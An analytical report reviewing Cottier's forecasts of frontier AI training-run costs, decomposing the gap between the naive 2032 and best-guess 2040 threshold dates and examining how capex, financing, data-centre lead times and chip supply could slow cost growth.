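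Cottier used Cotra's date for the slowdown, but her reason for that date doesn't fit his own cost estimate. She expected growth to slow because runs above $1 billion would be hard to finance, and she thought developers would reach that level in 2025. His estimate for 2025 was $380 million, so by her reasoning growth should have stayed fast for a little longer. If the cost grows at 0.49 OOM a year until it reaches $1 billion and at 0.2 OOM a year after that, the threshold date comes only about a year earlier (own arithmetic).

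### Why the starting cost is higher

The $60 million that the historical trend gives for the start of 2025 is a Method 1 figure, based on average chip prices. For his best guess, Cottier took Method 2 as his reference instead, since it uses actual chip prices and gives costs about twice as high. He then listed the errors that he thought remained in it:

| Source of error | Cottier's estimate | Correction to cost |
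|---|---|---|
| Negotiated discounts | Large buyers pay half the reported price, which affects 77% of systems | × 0.61 |
| Falling chip prices | Chips cost 25% less by the time a typical system uses them | × 0.75 |
| Cloud providers' profit | Costs are three times as high for the 20% of systems trained on rented chips | × 1.4 |
| Electricity | Adds 20% | × 1.2 |
| Networking and other hardware | Adds 20% | × 1.2 |
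| All five together | | × 0.92 (own arithmetic) |

Some of these numbers are better supported than others. The 77% is the share of systems in the dataset with a company involved, but the 50% discount is a guess, since Nvidia doesn't publish what its largest customers pay. For falling prices, Cottier averaged two estimates. One assumes that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve, which would make them 43% cheaper after two years. The other uses the actual prices of six Nvidia data-centre GPUs, which had fallen by only 7% on average over their first two years. The price of one of them, the V100, had risen by 20%. Cottier noted that the chip shortage around 2020 had pushed some of those prices up. Using the 7% alone would raise the combined correction from 0.92 to about 1.15 (own arithmetic), which is still close to one.

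The corrections for overestimates and underestimates therefore nearly cancel. Cottier said this surprised him and that he hadn't adjusted the numbers to make it happen. His independent impression was that Method 2 is about right on average, which makes Method 1 too low by a factor of two.

Later evidence supports Cottier's allowance for electricity but not the one for other hardware. He had written that he would be surprised if networking and similar equipment cost much more than a fifth as much as the chips. In the 2024 study's breakdown of the cost of a final run, the network alone cost nearly 40% as much as the chips, the rest of the servers about 65%, and electricity a little over 20% (own arithmetic from the published shares). Cottier and colleagues put electricity at 2% to 6% of the full cost of developing a model, which includes staff and experiments. Replacing his two allowances with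 the 2024 shares would raise Method 2's cost estimates by a factor of about 1.5 (own arithmetic).

In 2023 Cottier already suspected that Method 2 gave estimates that were too low, but for a different reason, which was that other people's estimates were much higher than his. For PaLM, from which Google made Minerva, three outside estimates based on cloud rental prices came to $9.2 million, $17 million and $23.1 million, against his $3.2 million by Method 1. Cottier took the $23.1 million estimate because its method was closest to his own, and subtracted Google Cloud's 55% long-term discount, which left $10.4 million. Doubling his own figure to allow for the difference between the methods gives $6.4 million, so the adjusted outside estimate was 1.6 times as high. He rounded this up to two because the calculation was imprecise.

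The doubling thus comes from one of three estimates for a single model, plus rounding. The same steps applied to the $17 million estimate would give a factor of 1.2 (own arithmetic). Two other models offer some support for a higher factor. For GPT-3, Lambda's $4.6 million estimate with the same discount is 1.9 times Cottier's Method 2 figure (own arithmetic). For AlphaGo Zero, Cottier estimated $1.5 million, but a 2017 *Wired* article reported that its hardware had cost as much as $35 million. Although he didn't find the article very trustworthy, he thought the true training cost was probably at least $17 million. Overall, the evidence that his cost estimates were too low is better than the evidence for any particular correction.

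Cottier also gave a wide range for the cost of individual systems. He assumed that the hardware price, the amount of compute and the working life of the chips could each be half or twice his estimate, and that utilisation could be from 10% to 60%. He drew these values at random 10,000 times, which gave true costs between a fifth and five times his cost estimate. In his all-things-considered view, he doubled both ends of this range, to 0.4 and 10 times the Method 2 figure.

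### From $60 million to $380 million

If true costs are twice Method 2's estimates, and Method 2's are twice Method 1's, then true costs are four times Method 1's. Multiplying $60 million by four gives $240 million, but the published starting cost is $380 million. For the independent impression, doubling $60 million gives $120 million, but the published figure is $200 million. Both published figures are about 1.6 times what the appendices imply (own arithmetic).

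Cottier did the final calculation in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet for uncertain quantities, and he doesn't explain the extra factor in his text. He may have reported an average where the appendix uses a midpoint. When a cost estimate could be five times too high or too low, the high values pull the average above the midpoint. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale with that range, the average is 1.6 times the midpoint (own arithmetic). This fits both figures, but that may be a coincidence. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the published interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is $287 million rather than $240 million.

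The discrepancy has a small effect on the forecast. At 0.2 OOM a year, costs grow by a factor of 1.6 each year, so starting from $240 million would delay the threshold date by one year.

Cottier seems to have been unsure of the starting cost himself. In the forum discussion, a reader concluded that large models would cost more than $100 million each by 2030, so only big technology companies could develop them. Cottier broadly agreed that leading models would become too expensive for others, but replied that even the biggest developers might plausibly be unwilling to spend $100 million on a final training run by 2030. His published ranges exclude that outcome, since even the lowest starting cost and slowest growth in his best-guess intervals give $174 million by then (own arithmetic).

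### Faster growth for a few years

Cottier's forecast uses a constant rate of 0.2 OOM a year, but he expected growth to vary. He thought the cost of the largest systems would most likely grow faster than 0.3 OOM a year over some period of two to five years before transformative AI arrived, because investment would speed up once AI could demonstrably have a major impact on the economy. He suggested, as an example, that automating 1% of all the jobs people do today might be enough. He was unsure how AI investment, revenue and spending on training affect one another, and recommended more research on it.

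On the best-guess path, the cost has to rise by 2.79 OOM in about 14 years to meet the 2040 date. That is an average of 0.2 OOM a year, so faster growth in some years requires slower growth in others. If the cost grew by 0.3 OOM a year for five years, it would have to average 0.14 OOM a year over the remaining nine, which is close to Cotra's long-term rate. If it grew at the historical rate of 0.49 OOM a year for five years, only 0.34 OOM would be left for the other nine, or growth of about 9% a year (own arithmetic).

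## How much of the gap comes from the growth rate, and how much from the starting cost?

On a logarithmic scale both forecasts are straight lines, so they can differ in only two ways, in height and in slope. They are easiest to compare from the start of 2025, where the best guess begins. At the historical rate, Minerva's $3.27 million grows to about $55 million by then. (Cottier's figure of $60 million comes from rounding the rate up to 0.5.) If *t* is the number of years since the start of 2025, the two forecasts are:

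naive: log₁₀(cost) = 7.74 + 0.49 × *t*

best guess: log₁₀(cost) = 8.58 + 0.20 × *t*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the ratio between them:

log₁₀(naive cost ÷ best-guess cost) = −0.84 + 0.29 × *t*

The −0.84 is the difference in starting cost. The best guess starts 6.9 times as high as the naive estimate, and that factor stays the same every year. The 0.29 is the difference in growth rate, which nearly doubles the naive cost relative to the best-guess cost each year (own arithmetic).

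Farmer and Lafond (2015) also use an equation of this form, in *How predictable is technological progress?*, to forecast the cost of technologies such as solar panels and transistors. They start with the logarithm of the latest known cost and add the estimated yearly change in that logarithm for each year ahead. An error in the estimated rate is multiplied by the number of years, but an error in the starting cost is not, so the growth rate matters more over a long enough period.

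### The costs year by year

The equations give these costs at the start of each year (own arithmetic):

| Year | Naive extrapolation | Best-guess forecast | Naive ÷ best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $55 million | $380 million | 0.14 |
| 2026 | $170 million | $600 million | 0.28 |
| 2027 | $520 million | $950 million | 0.55 |
| 2028 | $1.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.1 |
| 2030 | $15 billion | $3.8 billion | 4.1 |
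| 2032 | $150 billion | $9.6 billion | 15 |
| 2035 | $4.4 trillion | $38 billion | 115 |
| 2040 | $1.2 quadrillion | $380 billion | 3,200 |

The forecast that assumes slower growth is higher than the naive forecast, which continues the trend, until around the end of 2027, when both reach about $1.4 billion for the most expensive run. Cottier's independent impression starts at $200 million and grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. It crosses the naive forecast at almost the same time because it starts lower than the slower-growth forecast but grows faster (own arithmetic).

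The crossing point is uncertain mainly because the best guess's starting cost is uncertain. If that cost is $55 million, the bottom of Cottier's range, the two lines start together in 2025 and the naive one is higher from then on. If it is $1.5 billion, the top of the range, they don't cross until about the end of 2029 (own arithmetic).

This makes costs from the first few years easy to misread. Suppose the most expensive run at the start of 2026 cost $600 million. That matches the best guess for that date, but it is 3.5 times the naive figure, so someone who knew only the published dates might conclude that spending was growing even faster than the historical trend. A single cost from before the crossing mostly tests the starting costs, so testing the growth rates requires at least two costs, measured the same way, some years apart.

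### Changing one input at a time

The published dates of 2032 and 2040 differ in both inputs at once. Combining each starting cost with each growth rate separates the two effects:

| Starting cost | Growth of 0.49 OOM a year | Growth of 0.2 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 2032 | 2047 |
| $380 million at the start of 2025 | 2031 | 2039 |

The two dates on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are the naive extrapolation and the best guess, which Cottier's simulation put at 2040. The 2047 date matches the one from his large-scale trend because the rounded growth rate is the same. The 2031 date is this report's own calculation of when a run would cost $233 billion if Cottier was right that his method underestimated costs but wrong that growth would slow. Neither published forecast covers that case.

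The higher starting cost brings the date forward, but slower growth delays it by more. The size of each effect depends on which assumption is changed first. Changing the starting cost first moves the date from 2032.4 to 2030.7, and slower growth then delays it by 8.2 years. Changing the growth rate first delays the date by 14.4 years, and the higher starting cost then brings it forward by 7.8 years. The net delay is 6.5 years in either order. Averaged over the two orders, slower growth delays the date by about 11 years and the higher starting cost brings it forward by about five (own arithmetic). The published gap is eight years rather than 6.5 because of rounding and the extra year from the simulation.

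The order matters because the effect of a higher starting cost depends on how fast costs grow afterwards. An extra OOM at the start brings forecast dates forward by about two years if costs grow by 0.49 OOM a year, and by five years if they grow by 0.2. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, which tests AI systems, found a similar effect for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete without help. It found that this length was growing so fast that measurements wrong by a factor of ten would move its forecast dates by only around two years. An error of that size in the starting cost would move the dates in naive cost forecasts by about as much, but would move those in the best guess much further.

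The 2047 figure makes the starting cost look somewhat more important than it is, because it applies the slow rate from mid-2022, whereas the best guess applies it only from 2025. If Minerva's cost grows at the historical rate until 2025 and at 0.2 OOM a year after that, it reaches the threshold in 2043. Raising the 2025 cost from $55 million to $380 million then brings the date forward by about four years. The rest of the eight-year difference comes from the extra two and a half years of fast growth (own arithmetic).

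No plausible correction to the starting cost would close the gap by itself. The most expensive run would have to cost $7.7 billion at the start of 2025 for growth of 0.2 OOM a year to reach the threshold as early as the naive extrapolation does. That is 20 times Cottier's central estimate and five times the top of his range (own arithmetic). If costs start at his $380 million, the 0.39 OOM a year he used before cutting the growth rate would be enough to reach the threshold that early, so almost all of the gap between the published dates depends on that cut.

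### A small gap in dates and a large gap in dollars

The two forecasts for 2040 differ by a factor of more than 3,000, even though they reach the threshold only eight years apart. Both gaps are distances between the same two lines. The gap in dates is the horizontal distance at the threshold, and the gap in dollars is the vertical distance at a given date.

The naive line crosses the threshold in 2032, 6.5 years before the best-guess line. At that point the best-guess line, growing at 0.2 OOM a year, is still 1.3 OOM below the threshold, or a factor of 20. By the time it crosses, the naive line, growing at 0.49 OOM a year, is 3.2 OOM above the threshold. That is 1,600 times the threshold, or about $370 trillion (own arithmetic). The gap in cost is therefore a factor of 20 at the start of the 6.5 years and a factor of 1,600 at the end. For deciding how much electricity or how many chips the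 industry will need in a particular year, the difference in dollars is more useful than the difference in dates, which gives little idea of how far apart the forecasts are.

The naive figure for 2040, $1.2 quadrillion, can't be a literal prediction. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, about a tenth of that, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. In current dollars, output rose by about 4.6% a year from 2021 to 2025, and at that pace it would reach roughly $230 trillion in 2040. To reach $1.2 quadrillion by then, it would have to grow by about 17% a year from 2025, and a single training run would have to use all of it (own arithmetic, ignoring the difference between current and constant dollars).

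The naive path passes the world's 2025 output near the end of 2037, so growth has to slow before then, but not necessarily before 2032. Spending could follow the old trend to $233 billion and then stop growing, in which case the naive date would be exactly right. The limit set by world output is a good reason not to extend the trend to 2040, but only weak evidence for a slowdown that starts in 2025.

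In a comment under *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, the forum version of his report, Cottier cautioned a reader against taking the extrapolations too seriously, and he never presented them as what he expected.

### Why slow growth makes the date so uncertain

The date formula divides the remaining distance by the growth rate, and dividing by an uncertain number stretches one side of the range more than the other. From the best guess's starting cost, equal steps in the growth rate give very unequal steps in the date (own arithmetic):

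| Growth rate, OOM a year | Years from the start of 2025 | Year in which cost passes $233 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9.3 | 2034 |
| 0.25 | 11.2 | 2036 |
| 0.20 | 13.9 | 2039 |
| 0.15 | 18.6 | 2044 |
| 0.10 | 27.9 | 2053 |
| 0.05 | 55.8 | 2081 |

Lowering the growth rate from 0.3 to 0.25 delays the threshold date by less than two years, but lowering it by the same amount from 0.1 to 0.05 delays it by 28 years. At zero growth the cost never reaches the threshold, and for a negative rate the formula gives a meaningless date before 2025.

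This is probably why Cottier's first simulation, which drew growth rates from a probability distribution, gave nonsensical waits such as 100 years. A wait that long requires a growth rate below 0.028 OOM a year (own arithmetic), and a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0.2 includes a few values that low. If it also includes values arbitrarily close to zero, as a true bell curve does, the average wait isn't finite. A simulation still produces a finite average, but a few extreme draws can dominate it, so the result may differ greatly from one run to the next.

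The median, or middle value, doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the most extreme draws are. Farmer and Lafond forecast medians for a related reason. In their model, uncertainty about the growth rate makes the average future cost diverge as the forecast horizon grows, while the median does not.

The difference between averages and medians may also explain why Cottier's simulation gave 2040 when the formula gives 2039. If growth is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25 OOM a year, the average rate is 0.2, but the average wait is 14.9 years, compared with 13.9 at a constant rate of 0.2, because the slow case adds more years than the fast case saves (own arithmetic).

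To get an interval for the date, he gave up on the full distribution and ran the model with the two ends of the growth interval. According to his footnote in the Epoch AI report, he changed only the growth rate. But if the starting cost stays at $380 million, the table above gives 2034 and 2053. The published dates, 2033 and 2062, require extreme starting costs as well. The published range is therefore wider than a true 90% interval would be if the growth rate and the starting cost vary independently.

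A more careful calculation with the same inputs treats the growth rate and the logarithm of the starting cost as independent, each following a bell curve that matches Cottier's 90% interval for it. This gives a median date of about 2040 and a 90% interval of about 2034 to 2055 (own arithmetic). The interval ends seven years earlier than Cottier's range but is still very lopsided, with about six years before the median and 15 after it. The long tail is therefore a real feature of slow-growth forecasts, but its last seven years come from Cottier's shortcut.

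The naive interval, 2031 to 2036, is also lopsided, with one year before the central date and four after. Dividing by the growth rate explains only part of this, because Cottier's interval for past growth itself extends further below 0.49 OOM a year than above it. Faster growth also makes the date less sensitive to the rate. Lowering the rate by 0.01 OOM a year delays the naive date by about two and a half months and the best-guess date by more than eight months (own arithmetic).

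The naive interval would be wider if it counted more than the uncertainty in the growth rate. In the model that Farmer and Lafond use, costs also receive a random shock each year, and the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error of a forecast is then proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged rate. With 13 years of data and a forecast 9.9 years ahead, the terms are 9.9 and 7.5. An interval for the logarithm of cost that included both would be about 1.5 times as wide as one that included only the second (own arithmetic). This is only a rough guide to Cottier's forecast, because he fitted a line to many separate systems, and the scatter of systems around a line isn't the same thing as yearly shocks to the record cost.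 Still, a single very expensive project or a year of weak investment could move the record away from the trend for a long time, even if the estimated growth rate was correct.

### What the overlap means

The two published intervals overlap from 2033 to 2036, but the forecasts reach those years for different reasons. The naive extrapolation reaches them only if growth is slower than its central estimate, and the best guess only if costs start higher or grow faster than expected. To reach the threshold at the start of 2035, for instance, Minerva's cost would have to grow by 0.39 OOM a year, while $380 million in 2025 would have to grow by 0.28. The intervals for the growth rates don't overlap, so the dates overlap only because the best guess starts from a higher cost.

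The shared years also have different probabilities under the two forecasts. The naive interval ends in 2036, which implies about a 95% chance that a run will have cost $233 billion by then. With the bell curves described above, the best guess implies only about a one-in-four chance by the end of that year (own arithmetic).

A run that crossed the threshold in 2034 or 2035 would fall within both forecasts' 90% intervals. The costs of earlier runs would distinguish the forecasts better. On the two paths that meet at the start of 2035, the most expensive run in 2030 costs $2.7 billion if the path starts from Minerva and $9.4 billion if it starts from the best guess's $380 million (own arithmetic).

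## What could slow the growth of training costs?

The gap between 2032 and 2040 depends on whether and when spending on the largest runs slows. A developer spends part of its computing budget on a final training run. That budget is part of what the industry spends on AI computing, which it funds from earnings and investment. Limits at any of these levels could slow the growth of training costs.

So far, training costs and AI developers' total spending on computing have grown much faster than the larger sums that the hyperscalers, the companies that own the biggest data centres, bring in and invest. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year. Josh You, a researcher there, found similar growth in developers' total spending on computing, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives as 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. For the hyperscalers, Epoch AI fitted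 trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. It did this for capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, and for operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before any investment.

| Amount | Growth a year | In OOM a year (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times | 0.60 |
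| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5 times | 0.54 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times | 0.48 |
| Hyperscalers' capex | 1.7 times | 0.23 |
| Hyperscalers' operating cash flow | 1.23 times | 0.09 |

The first three rates are close to or above the naive extrapolation's 0.49 OOM a year, while the rate for capex is close to the best guess's 0.2. A small part of a total can grow faster than the total for years, but its growth has to slow once it makes up most of the total.

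### The size of the whole industry

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much room the leading developers have left to increase their share of the world's AI computing power. It estimates that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, were running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these, or 10% to 15%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The five best-equipped developers, which also include xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

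The two leaders' share of the world's computing power has been rising. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so You estimated that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025. He gave an illustration in which the two leaders start with a fifth of the total and both growth rates continue. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

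You cautioned that the data cover too short a period to establish either trend. The two leaders may also run out of room to increase their share of the world's computing sooner than in his example. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown by only 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. The world's total can't keep tripling for long if the yearly additions grow more slowly than that. If the leaders' computing grew 4 times a year and the world's grew 2.5 times, their share would rise from a fifth to all of it in about three and a half years, instead of the five and a half that You's rates imply (own arithmetic).

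Once the leaders have most of the world's computing, they can add more only as fast as the industry builds it. Fourfold annual growth would then require total AI capex to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips, according to a calculation by You. AI capex was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. He thought growth could continue at that pace only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

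If the largest training runs started taking a constant share of hyperscalers' capex, their cost would grow by 0.23 OOM a year, which is well within Cottier's interval for the best guess. The cost would rise from his figure of $380 million in 2025 to the $233 billion threshold in 2037 (own arithmetic).

You's argument supports Cottier's slower growth rate better than it supports his assumption that the slowdown would start in 2025. The leaders still had room to expand in 2026 and may have it until about 2029. If the cost grows at the historical rate until the start of 2029 and by 0.23 OOM a year after that, it reaches the threshold in 2033 using the best guess's starting cost, or in 2036 using Minerva's (own arithmetic). A slowdown of the size Cottier expected could therefore come too late to delay the threshold until near the date he forecast.

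Spending on a single run also has more room to grow than a company's total spending. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much to buy as the amortised cost of the run. At that ratio, a $600 million run, the best-guess figure for early 2026, would need $12 billion of hardware, or a little over 1% of a year's AI capex. If the cost of the largest run grew by 0.49 OOM a year and capex by 0.23 OOM, the hardware for that run would take almost five years to reach a fifth of a year's capex (own arithmetic). Developers would have to put an ever larger share of their chips into one run, which they may not be willing to do.

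Growth in the industry's capex could also slow, but so far it hasn't. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capex by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Analysts have also raised their expectations. In July, FactSet (2026) cited estimates of more than $690 billion for five hyperscalers in 2026 and more than $900 billion by 2028, which implies growth of only about 14% a year after 2026 (own arithmetic). By the end of October, the industry expected $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). That would roughly continue the 70% trend for another year.

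That trend can't last until 2040 either. If AI capex is $1 trillion in 2026 and grows by 70% a year, it will exceed the world's 2025 output by 2035 (own arithmetic). A forecaster who ties training costs to capex must therefore expect a second slowdown, unless the largest runs account for a growing share of capex.

### Money from lenders and investors

Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025 because runs costing more than $1 billion would be harder to finance. Developers now need far more than that. Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) is a case study of how Anthropic raised the money.

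In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for data centres. Anthropic didn't borrow this money itself.

To finance Anthropic's chips, a company set up for the purpose borrows from investment funds and banks, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can have the TPUs sold if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would fare in a bad year, so Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the TPUs, and then covers what the guaranteed lenders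 are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

The interest rates show roughly what this guarantee is worth. Lenders supplied $24 billion at 5.75% with Broadcom's support, and another $6 billion, also guaranteed, at one percentage point above US government debt. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. Its lenders are also last in line for repayment, so the guarantee accounts for at most the 2.75-point difference between 5.75% and 8.5%.

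The data centres work in a similar way. At five sites, separate project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, rents the buildings and leases the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, lenders see some risk and charge 7.75% interest at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites.

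Hutcheson concluded that finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier computing in the near term. The case is good evidence for that, because investors committed much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, also describe the chip deal as the first of a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

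The chip debt is weaker evidence that investors would pay for a single enormous training run. Chips that train a model can serve customers afterwards, so the lenders are counting on demand for computing in general. Nearly nine-tenths of the debt also relies on Broadcom's promise (own arithmetic). Investors lent only $4.5 billion backed solely by Anthropic's payments and the machines.

The suppliers and cloud companies behind such deals have since come under more pressure. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capex would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter. According to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, they spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of the year and brought in $542.9 billion. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. 王 reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet,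 which guarantees the Fluidstack rents, spent $9.1 billion more than it brought in during the third quarter. These companies were all still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, but they now need outside money to keep increasing their spending.

Outside funding costs some companies more than others. According to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט*, investors placed orders worth about $115 billion for a $25 billion Microsoft bond issue in October. In the same week, the rating agency S&P changed its outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative and forecast a cash deficit of $71 billion for 2027. Meta announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, and two of its chip suppliers, Nvidia and AMD, said they would buy some of them. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*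 that investors appeared to be growing wary of data-centre spending.

If outside money stopped growing, capex would eventually have to grow in line with cash flow, at 23% (0.09 OOM) a year. That is below the low end of Cottier's best-guess interval. Finance is therefore a weak limit in 2026 but could become a severe one. This could happen quickly because outside money depends on what investors believe about future revenue.

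### Construction, chips and power

Even a developer with enough money has to wait for someone to build what it orders. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave estimates of how long that takes:

| Developer's investment in computing | Main constraint | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
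| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Long waits slow growth because investors prefer to expand in stages. They pay for one expansion, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, which delays the next decision. In mid-2025, OpenAI's stock of computing was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have been worth $1 trillion by around 2030, but with the longer waits, Epoch AI expected this around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion over that time means average growth of about 0.19 orders of magnitude a year (own arithmetic), close to the 0.2 that Cottier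 reached by a different argument.

The estimate of one year per tenfold increase is rough. When discussing how they might be wrong, the researchers put the figure at eight months and say it could be only four. They also mention that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Their argument applies to a developer's total computing as well. They thought developers could keep increasing the computation in their largest runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a bigger share of that total.

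Developers have not slowed down since. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The lead-time forecast started from slower growth, of 2.2 times a year. But companies had planned many of 2026's new data centres a year or two earlier, so longer waits may not yet have had their full effect.

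Anthropic found ways to shorten the wait for computing capacity. Its five new data centres come from several developers who already had land, permits and power connections, so they can build at the same time. It also agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from xAI, and part of a second xAI site, for up to $15 billion a year. Rental deals like this let one AI developer grow faster than construction allows, but they take computing from another, so they use up the room for growth that You measured.

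The time needed to build large data centres could slow the growth of training costs. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a June 2026 finding by Cottier that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of about 0.52 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year in computing power, or 0.35 OOM a year in cost after subtracting the improvement in chips (own arithmetic). The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2, had computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion holds the record then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months (own arithmetic).

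In 2026, Microsoft cut its planned capex by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, as Fitzgerald notes. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September instead of about $50 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, and expected some of the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027. Such a delay postpones spending by some months and has little effect on growth over a decade.

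Shortages can also limit chip production. In 2025, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits next to the processor) and advanced packaging (the step that joins the two) were scarce, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Production can still rise quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a doubling in the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026.

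A chip shortage is more likely to slow growth in the amount of computing used for training than growth in its cost. The cost of a training run is the amount of computing multiplied by its price, and shortages raise the price. The hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026 (You). A developer who buys 20% less computing at that higher price spends about 4% more than before (own arithmetic). The smaller run matters for forecasts of AI progress, but the shortage would barely change a forecast of training cost.

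Chip supply alone may not prevent training costs from growing as fast as even the naive extrapolation until 2030. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that by 2030 there could be enough chips for a training run with between 5,000 and 300,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. At the low end, that run would cost about $20 billion if chips keep improving at the historical rate (own arithmetic). For the start of 2030, the naive extrapolation gives $15 billion and the best guess gives $3.8 billion.

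Training costs could also grow more slowly if training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier language models have trained for 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers will reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. A longer run uses up more of the hardware's working life, so it has a higher amortised cost even on the same chips. If training costs grow by 3.5 times a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth without that factor would be 2.5 times a year, or 0.40 OOM instead of 0.54 (own arithmetic). Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would have to buy and power them.

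A $233 billion training run at the nine-month limit would need hardware worth about $1 trillion, because hardware loses roughly 30% of its value in a year of use, according to the 2024 cost study by Cottier and colleagues, and so a little under a quarter in nine months. That is 30 times the value of Anthropic's TPU deal and about equal to the whole industry's AI capex for 2026. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so this hardware would need more than 25 gigawatts of power, at least 13 times what all of OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic). A shorter run at the same cost would need more hardware and power. To reach the threshold in 2032, a developer would have to start ordering chips, sites and power plants on this scale before the end of the decade.

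### The final run's share of the budget

The cost of the final run also depends on how a developer divides its computing between final runs and other research. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, 23% of MiniMax's and 12% of Z.ai's. A developer can therefore spend more on research while its final runs get cheaper, or make its final runs more expensive without increasing its budget.

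GPT-5, released in 2025, very likely used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Every earlier model in the series had used more than the one before it. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was still on course to rise, from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an explanation for the smaller run.

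Developers first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it for particular uses, such as solving problems step by step. Until 2024, pre-training typically used about 100 times as much computation as post-training. Then researchers found ways to make post-training far more effective, so that a model could match an older one with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million.

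OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training at that scale would have needed many more experiments and more high-quality data, and competitors were pressuring the company to release something soon. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI therefore improved a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

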